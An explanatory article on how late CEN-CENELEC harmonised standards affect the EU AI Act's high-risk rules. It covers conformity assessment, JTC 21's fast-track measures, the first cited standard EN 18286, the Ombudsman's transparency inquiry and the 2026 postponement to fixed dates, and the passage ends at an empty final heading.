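# What happens to AI rules when technical standards arrive late

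## How European law relies on technical standards

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements for a product, process or service, such as how a manufacturer should test a lift cable. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but many European Union (EU) product safety laws depend on standards because the laws set broad safety goals and leave the technical detail to private standards bodies. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the EU adopted in 2024, works this way. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or identifies people by their faces. European standards were supposed to be ready before those rules took effect, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules, giving the delay as one reason.

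Late standards are a recurring problem in European product law because the legal deadline doesn't depend on when the standards are ready. Legislators write the date of application, the day from which companies must obey a duty, into the law, while standards bodies finish when their members agree on a text.

### Broad requirements and technical detail

The division of labour dates from 1985, when European legislators adopted the New Approach. Before that, they often tried to write technical detail into the legislation. Under the New Approach, legislation contains only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the rest, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

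Article 15 of the AI Act shows how much the law can leave to technical standards. A provider, roughly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, must design a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article sets no level for any kind of system and no method for measuring it. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission gave that work to the standards bodies. It ordered specifications for how providers would select and declare accuracy metrics and measure the results reliably, with special metrics for particular kinds of system where justified.

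*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) governs the relationship between the Commission and the standards bodies. It defines a harmonised standard as one that a European standardisation organisation adopts at the Commission's request, for the application of EU laws that harmonise product rules across the member states. The three European standardisation organisations are CEN, which covers standards generally; CENELEC, which covers electrical technology; and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which drafts the AI standards.

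### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission formally asks one or more of the three European standards organisations to write it. The Commission sets the subjects, the requirements for the content and a deadline. Before issuing the request, it must consult the organisations and EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. It also needs the backing of a committee of member state representatives. An organisation that receives a request has a month to accept or refuse it.

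The current AI request covers ten subjects:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- record-keeping through automatic logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- providers' quality management systems
- conformity assessment, meaning the check that a system meets the legal requirements before sale

Each harmonised standard must contain an "Annex Z" that matches its clauses to the articles of the AI Act and lists any relevant requirements it does not cover. The European Commission also required the standards to include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", so that an assessor could tell whether a system meets the standard.

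Next, experts appointed by national standards bodies write the text in the committee and its working groups. Commission officials attend as observers. Seven had registered for JTC 21 when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. Their job was to explain the law and spot problems early, and they could neither vote nor draft text. During drafting, national bodies must not take any action that could prejudice the European standard, so a single country's body has little room to fill the gap on its own.

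When a draft is ready, it goes out for public enquiry, where any interested party can comment, and then to a formal vote. Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request for a standard and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. Companies whose experts helped to write the text have no vote of their own.

The finished standard then goes to the Commission, which assesses whether it fulfils the request and satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission can use outside consultants for this assessment, but for the AI standards it chose to rely on its own staff. They work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For instance, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. The Commission can reject a standard but cannot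 rewrite its technical content.

This assessment can be strict. JTC 21 could draw on existing international AI standards, and the Commission examined whether one of them, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, could serve for the AI Act's article on quality management. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system were different. A company can therefore comply fully with a well-known international AI standard and gain no formal advantage under the AI Act.

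If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. Lawyers call this step citation. It gives the standard its legal effect, and until then even a standard that has passed its final vote has none. The Official Journal publishes only the reference, and national standards bodies sell the text, although in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. If a member state or the European Parliament later lodges a formal objection, the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

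Setting a standard takes six years on average, and on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut this to four, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission had at first allowed just under two years for the AI standards, from May 2023 to April 2025, so the missed deadline is not very surprising.

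The 2012 Regulation also gives the Commission little power to enforce a deadline, and it sets no fine for lateness. The main pressure is financial. The EU pays its grants for standards work as lump sums and, except in justified cases, pays only if the organisation adopts the standard within the requested period. The October proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim outputs of the standards work to support a claim that they comply. The proposal is for a new regulation that would repeal the one from 2012, as Adach (2026) noted in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank that promotes open technologies.

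### What a company gains from a cited standard

A company that follows a cited harmonised standard obtains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that such manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant", which is a little too strong, because the presumption applies only to those requirements and an authority with good evidence can rebut it.

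Following a cited standard changes who has to prove what. Suppose two companies sell similar high-risk systems that must meet Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. The first has a cited standard and records that it followed each relevant clause. An inspector who doubts its oversight arrangements has to show what is wrong with them. The second has no cited standard, so it must interpret Article 14 itself, decide which controls a human supervisor needs, choose its own tests and explain in its technical documentation why the result satisfies the law. An inspector can disagree with any of those steps, so even if its work is excellent, the company cannot be certain that it complies until an authority or a court has reviewed it.

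Neither company has to use a standard. The 2012 Regulation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and a provider may ignore a cited standard and prove compliance by other means. Elsewhere in EU law, a standard can become mandatory if legislation refers to it directly, as the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body, noted in its highlights of a hearing on the system. The Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since its *James Elliott* judgment of 2016, although their use remains voluntary.

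The law therefore still applies when a standard is missing. Each provider and, in some cases, an outside assessor then makes the first decision about what the law requires in practice, instead of a standards committee.

The AI Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a substitute for harmonised standards. These are the Commission's own technical rules, and they carry the same presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, two conditions must both be met. First, the standardisation organisations must have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, delivered something that does not match it, or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must have cited no harmonised standard for the requirements in question, and must not be likely to cite one within a reasonable period. The Commission therefore cannot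 adopt common specifications just because a standard is late if it is likely to cite that standard soon.

The Commission must then consult an advisory forum and put its text through a committee of member state representatives. Once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications. The legislators described common specifications as "an exceptional fall back solution" in a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. When the Commission answered the Ombudsman, it was aware of the delay in JTC 21 but had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It mentioned guidance as a possible way to fill the gap. Guidance can help a company interpret the law, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

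Common specifications are also less voluntary than standards. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements at least as well. The AI Act does not require this of a provider that departs from a harmonised standard.

### Where standards fit into the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices and imposes transparency duties on some systems, including those that generate images or text. It leaves most others alone. Standards matter mainly for high-risk systems, the category just below banned practices. A system can fall into this category in two ways.

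Under the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including biometrics (point 1), critical infrastructure (point 2), employment (point 4) and the administration of justice (point 8). Annex I lists existing EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

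The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the EU builds corresponding requirements into the sector's own rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

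Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires providers to run a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products.

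A separate chapter of the AI Act sets duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Harmonised standards could also give a presumption of conformity with these duties, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with later updates. The Commission instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no such presumption.

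### How a missing standard can change who checks

Before a provider sells a high-risk system, either the provider or a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task) must carry out a conformity assessment. Article 43 of the AI Act determines which of them does it, and for some systems that depends on whether standards exist.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own compliance, with no outsider involved. Employment falls under point 4 of Annex III, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page gives internal control as the only procedure for points 2 to 8. The steps are in Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether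 the software meets the essential requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation. Harmonised standards give the company common criteria for these judgements, and without them it also has to set the criteria itself.

Software that identifies people at a distance by their faces is a biometric system under point 1. If the company has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where those are available, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If neither standards nor specifications exist, or if the company applies only part of a standard, a notified body must assess both its quality management system and its technical documentation.

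| Situation | Hiring tool | Biometric system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider fully applies cited harmonised standards | Provider assesses itself | Provider chooses: itself or a notified body |
| Provider applies only part of a cited standard | Provider assesses itself | Notified body |
| Common specifications fill the gap and the provider applies them | Provider assesses itself | Provider chooses: itself or a notified body |
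| Neither standards nor common specifications exist | Provider assesses itself | Notified body |

The biometric column reflects a sensible idea, that a company should not be the only judge of its own system when there is no agreed standard to judge it by. But the legislators applied this idea to only one of the eight areas in Annex III. For a hiring tool, the lack of standards makes self-assessment harder to do well and harder for anyone else to verify, yet it does not trigger an additional check. The European Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas, and in doing so must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

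The capacity of notified bodies also matters for biometric systems. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that needs a notified body but cannot find one has no ordinary way to bring its system to market.

CEN and CENELEC published the first finished AI standard in October 2026. It deals with quality management, the subject of Article 17, so it will not allow biometric providers to assess themselves. That right depends on standards for the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and JTC 21 was still working on those standards.

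Providers cannot always choose a notified body as their outside assessor. If a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority (a public regulator that checks products already on sale) takes the notified body's place. In 2026, the European Union added another exception for systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission's AI Office is in most cases responsible for any outside assessment of these systems that Article 43 requires, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf.

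Who checks a product under Annex I can also depend on AI standards. Some EU product laws, such as those for toys, let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. Under Article 43, as amended in 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's essential requirements. The amended text adds that a manufacturer does not have to choose outside assessment merely because its product contains such a system. It is unclear how the two provisions fit together while the AI standards are missing, but the first is harder to disregard because it sets an explicit condition. If that condition applies, a company making a toy with a high-risk AI system could follow every toy safety standard in force and still need a notified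 body because JTC 21 had not finished the AI standards.

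## The late standards for high-risk AI systems

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, in a request the standards bodies call M/593, and gave them until April 2025. Legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, so the Commission took the subjects for the standards from its 2021 proposal. JTC 21 therefore began drafting against a text that would change. The Commission expected to update the request later, and by February 2024 its annual work programme for standardisation included a revision.

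CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, but in September 2024, two months after the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, they reported "significant delays". In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed every draft. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

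No standard was finished by the end of April. On 23 June 2025 the European Commission replaced the request with a second one, M/613, which followed the final text of the law and set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had two months to send in an updated work plan, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the standards were due. The August deadline seems to have been impossible to meet, because none of the requested standards had yet gone to public enquiry, which alone takes about three months.

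The committee's secretariat, at Danish Standards, seems to have been working to a new deadline of August 2026, the month in which the high-risk rules were then due to apply. It gave that date in its slides for national officials, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). But the Commission's decision set the deadline as August 2025, and European Parliament Research also counts August 2025 as a missed deadline. The secretariat expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so even the later deadline looked doubtful.

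### The October 2025 measures

By autumn 2025 the high-risk rules were less than a year away. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the whole standards programme, intervened twice. On 30 September they stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, and they kept the freeze until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers the committee's work, reported the decision in its November issue. JTC 21 had also been working on standards outside the request. One that it finished in 2026 sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, which is not among the Commission's ten subjects.

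At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the boards went further and asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the text, would receive these drafts for information and final comments. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a formal vote if it was approved at public enquiry. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

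Skipping the formal vote also saves the time a committee normally spends revising its draft in response to comments from the public enquiry, before the members vote on the revised text. Under the October measures, JTC 21 would deal with those comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing straight after publication. The published standard could therefore contain a serious fault that an outsider had reported during the enquiry. The Commission might still catch the fault in its assessment, but if it did not, companies could rely on the faulty clause until a second edition came out.

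MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported within days that several of the key people involved opposed the move. They were concerned about consensus, the principle that a standard reflects general agreement among those who take part. According to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), committee members warned that a smaller circle of drafters and fewer stages would weaken consensus and could seriously harm standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects members found hardest to agree on. This makes the objection stronger, because a small group can produce a text faster than a large one, but members will still disagree about subjects such as bias when it is finished.

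CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted their institutional partners and the EU-funded groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. They argued that the small group would only help to consolidate the drafts and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. These arguments deal better with the complaint about who may comment than with the one about who decides on the wording. The chair of JTC 21 then prepared an implementation plan with the leaders of the working groups to take account of the experts' concerns. At the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission supported the measures, and the committee saw a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The calendar suggests JTC 21 still meant to work through at least some comments before publication.

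### How far each standard has got

Some of the Commission's ten subjects share a draft, and others need several. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard, "EN" marks a finished one, and "ISO/IEC" marks a text for which the international standards bodies lead the drafting. The stages for December 2025 come from that month's issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and those for October 2026 come from European Parliament Research.

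| Subject | AI Act article | Main texts | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Working group resolving objections to the draft | In development |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 (quality and governance), prEN 18283 (bias) | No working draft yet | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1, ISO/IEC 24970 | European draft due for enquiry in January 2026; international draft at enquiry | In development |
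| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-1 | Due for enquiry in January 2026 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 | Due for enquiry in January 2026 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2, prEN 18281 (computer vision), ISO/IEC 23282 (language) | Main draft due for enquiry in February 2026 | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Due for enquiry in February 2026 | In development |
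| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Drafters rewriting it after Commission comments | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | At public enquiry | Finished and cited |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework | First draft due that month | In development |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management.

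JTC 21 has reorganised some of the drafts since December 2025. A list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, divides prEN 18229-1 into three drafts, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight. The list is undated but was made after EN 18286 was finished. It also includes an unfinished technical report called "Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act", which JTC 21 started in 2025 to tell companies what to expect from the standards in case they came late.

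The slowest draft affects providers of biometric systems most, because they need standards for all of Articles 9 to 15 before they can assess their own systems. A finished standard on human oversight will not help them much while the one on datasets is missing.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace this one if JTC 21 has not finished all the standards by then. The Commission has already replaced the request once, and CEN and CENELEC must tell it promptly if they need more time.

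### EN 18286, the first finished standard

EN 18286 covers quality management systems. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards began the meeting at which they adopted the emergency measures. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July. The draft could have gone straight to publication after the enquiry, but approval took another five months, so the committee probably worked through the comments first.

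On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The provider needs to check the standard's Annex Z, which lists any gaps in coverage, and the decision, because the Commission can attach restrictions when it cites a standard.

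EN 18286 sets out how a company in any sector should set up, run and improve a quality management system. It changes little for now, because no provider has to comply with Article 17 before December 2027, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it in stronger terms: "This standard changes everything." It does give companies an early and fairly secure basis for their internal procedures, which take time to build.

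According to CEN and CENELEC, the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. As a quality management standard, it can only govern how an organisation handles them. For example, it can require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a procedure for testing the software, put someone in charge of the tests and keep the results. The standards on accuracy and bias would have to specify how accurate the software must be and how large a difference between male and female applicants is acceptable, but those standards do not exist yet. The company could therefore comply fully with EN 18286 and still have no presumption that its software is good enough to sell.

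The Commission's checklist for assessing standards does not fit EN 18286 well. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but a quality management standard almost has to set requirements for the company. The Commission still cited EN 18286, which suggests that officials are willing to adapt a checklist written for ordinary products.

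### Why the standards are late

Most explanations for the delay come from the Commission and the committee's leaders, who shared responsibility for the work. Readers can still compare their accounts with the order in which the drafts progressed.

The original deadline is part of the problem. The Commission allowed just under two years for all ten subjects, but even EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, took about three years from request to approval.

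The secretariat told national officials that the AI standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and the Commission gave much the same reason when it moved the deadline. The order of the drafts mostly supports this explanation. Quality management was an established subject long before the AI Act, and its standard was finished first. The dataset standard has to define how to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Two and a half years after the request, JTC 21 had no working draft of it and was still asking for contributions. Cybersecurity fits the explanation less well, because it is also an established field but its draft was far from ready.

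The AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, while earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety. In written answers to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that this "might appear as a new challenge". *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Galvagna, 2023), had argued that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret such rights. An engineer can measure a cable's strength by loading it until it breaks, but testing a hiring tool for discrimination requires someone to decide first which groups to compare and how much difference is too much, and technical knowledge does not settle either question.

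The evidence that this slowed the work is indirect but fairly good. Members had particular trouble agreeing on datasets and bias, which are closely related to discrimination. The risk management draft has to cover risks to rights as well as to health and safety. By December 2025 it had received more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text, although it is not clear how many of them concerned rights.

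International standards saved the committee less time than it had hoped. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) described the new committee as a way to support the work of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI. But the Commission will accept standards based on international texts only if they are compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act, and it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined that year to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC. The committee then had to write more of the text itself. Where it still used the international process, it gave up control of the schedule. ISO registered the draft logging standard on 17 September 2025, but voting could not open until 18 November because time was set aside for translation, and it then ran for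 almost three months.

The final text of the AI Act was published in July 2024, when almost 14 of the 23 months that the Commission had allowed for the standards were gone. This late publication largely explains the first missed deadline. It explains much less of the later delay, because the Commission kept the same ten subjects in its second request and, by October 2026, the committee had had the final text for more than two years.

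A shortage of people with the right expertise is the best-supported explanation for the delays, because the committee and the Commission arrived at versions of it from different positions. The secretariat said that the high level of interest in AI had brought in many people who had never drafted a standard. In Copenhagen, the Commission put the delays largely down to a shortage of technical expertise. Both can be true, because a committee can have plenty of people who comment on a text and few who can write it, and each comment takes up the writers' time. About 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting, while the group working on datasets was short of contributions. The secretariat asked national bodies to support their new experts and send in better comments, and France's standards body, AFNOR, began preparing training material with EU money.

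The Commission's reviews also caused delays. In autumn 2025 the cybersecurity group sent its draft to the Commission before public enquiry. The Commission replied with a list of improvements the draft needed before it could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. Without the review, the draft would have reached enquiry sooner, but it would probably have failed the Commission's final assessment, as standards often did when the Commission relied on outside consultants. In November 2025 the Commission decided to assess every requested AI standard before public enquiry, so some of the time spent on reviews now may be saved later. The review of February 2025 is harder to defend. Commission officials had been attending the committee's meetings since it began, and problems with the structure and scope of the standards would have been easier to fix in the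 first year than two months before the deadline.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 experts in JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, Euronews (2025) reported in January 2025. Together these two groups made up 55 percent of the members, while civil society organisations made up 9 percent. Almost a quarter of the company and consultancy representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon.

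The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different count, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they appear to, because a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it and some of the independents could be consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory would count as business. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. The questionnaire results are on an online platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

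Influence depends on more than numbers, and some of the non-business groups hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. All four receive EU grants, which cover their standards work in all fields and range from about €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The Commission has acknowledged that the cost of taking part and the length of the process remain obstacles for them.

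The Commission does not regard a strong business presence as a fault in itself. It argued that industry has the technical knowledge needed to draft these standards and that companies are their main users. This argument has some merit, particularly when the committee is short of technical experts. But a provider that helps write the standard for human oversight also helps decide how much oversight its own products will need, so the public has good reason to want to know who that provider is.

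### Public access and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Like other European standards, EN 18286 is for sale (iTeh's online shop page *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice weakened the case for selling standards on 5 March 2024. The Commission had refused requests from two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for copies of harmonised standards. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

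The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference, so the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission also argued that it must refuse to release such documents, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, anyone has been able to ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, while the other AI drafts remain closed except during public enquiry. People can therefore read the rules once the committee has settled them, but they cannot find out who argued for which version.

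Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. The Commission objected that its expert groups must be free of conflicts of interest, and that the same rule in JTC 21 would shut out every company that provides AI systems. This is a fair argument against excluding people with an interest, but not against requiring them to declare it, which the complaint also asked for. On disclosure, the Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and that it would first have to assess how disclosure would affect their business model.

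Anjinho was not satisfied at first. In April 2026 she wrote to the Commission's president that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, so there could still be an overriding public interest in those documents, contrary to what the Commission had argued (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She also asked whether the Commission had any legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

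The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises her decision, in which she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. She also made a series of suggestions, which she publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to follow them, but if it does, the changes could still affect the AI standards, most of which JTC 21 had yet to finish.

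## The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules

In autumn 2025, companies preparing for the high-risk rules had less than a year left and no finished standard to work from. Some asked the EU to change the law. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), an AI industry position paper dated 14 October, said that the timetable had proved too ambitious and that the standards were unlikely to be ready.

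The Commission was then asking the public how to simplify EU digital law, and had received 513 replies by the same day. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), business representatives wanted later dates for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and individual citizens disputed the need for a delay. Small firms, however, asked for guidance, support tools and simpler procedures rather than changes to the law.

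The Commission may have decided on the postponement late. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft package would merge several data laws but leave the AI timetable unchanged. Nine days later, the Commission proposed delaying it. However, the Commission published the AI changes as a separate proposal, so the draft may have covered only the data laws.

### The Commission's conditional start date

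The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would start the high-risk rules only after the Commission confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available (quoted in William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025). The rules would apply to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, six months after that decision and to Annex I products, such as medical devices, 12 months after it. The latest start dates would be 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, even if the Commission made no decision.

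If the Commission had taken its decision on 1 December 2026, providers of hiring tools would have had to comply from 1 June 2027, six months before the latest date, and makers of medical devices from 1 December 2027, eight months before theirs. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have changed nothing, because the transition periods would have ended in March and September 2028, each after the latest date for the rules it covered.

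| Version | Annex III rules apply | Annex I rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposal, with a decision on 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| Proposal, with a decision on 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

To bring the Annex III rules forward, the Commission had to decide before 2 June 2027, and for the Annex I rules before 2 August 2027. It could not decide until the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, so the Annex III rules could not have applied before late January 2027. They could therefore have been moved forward by about ten months at most.

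The European Commission's proposal would have given the Commission a lot of discretion over when the rules started. The support measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission could have decided that good guidelines were enough and started the rules with most of the standards missing, or waited for every standard.

Under the European Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have applied by two final dates at the latest, even if the standards and support tools were not ready. The Commission's public summary, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), was misleading on this point because it said companies would have to apply the rules only "once the necessary support tools and standards are in place". The Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, was more accurate.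 Its timeline has "Rules apply in any case" beside both dates.

### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

The Council, where member state governments negotiate EU laws, agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It dropped the conditional decision and turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones. Two parliamentary committees backed the same dates five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions.

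Business groups disagreed about when the rules should start, as Niestadt recorded. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date to depend on the standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that the legislators chose.

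Recital 40 of the final law explains the new dates but gives no reason for dropping the mechanism. The most likely reason is legal certainty. In December 2025, the law firm William Fry pointed out that nobody knew when the standards would be in place or when the Commission would decide, and it advised clients to keep preparing. A company that waited for the decision would have had only six months to set up a quality management system, document its product and complete a conformity assessment.

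The two designs also give the people involved different reasons to hurry or delay. Under the Commission's mechanism, finishing the standards could have made the rules apply sooner, and some of the people writing the standards worked for companies that would have to obey those rules. On the day of the proposal, Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act negotiations for the Parliament, wrote in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that such a company would do its best "to delay standards even further" so that the latest dates would apply.

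There was a risk that companies would hold up work on the standards to delay the rules, but they could gain ten months at most. They would then have to comply without a presumption of conformity, and biometric providers would also need an outside assessor.

The mechanism would also have put the Commission in the awkward position of judging whether its own guidelines were adequate. If the guidelines were late, the rules would have started later, as many companies wanted anyway. Companies and campaign groups would probably have lobbied over the decision until it was made.

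Because the dates are fixed, finishing a standard early cannot bring the rules forward. It gives companies more time to use the standard before the rules apply, so companies on the committee have a better reason to finish it. The Commission can no longer start the rules early, and it cannot delay them without new legislation. CEN and CENELEC also face more pressure, because after 2 December 2027 companies will have to interpret binding rules on their own wherever a standard is missing.

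One bad incentive remains, because companies have seen the legislators postpone the rules when standards were late, and some may hope they will do so again. The Commission's version had the same weakness, because its latest possible dates were also set in ordinary legislation that Parliament and the Council could amend.

The legislators probably gave up little by dropping the option of an early start. Only one standard had been cited by October 2026, so the Commission would have struggled to justify a decision before June 2027 unless it relied mainly on guidelines.

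### A narrow finish

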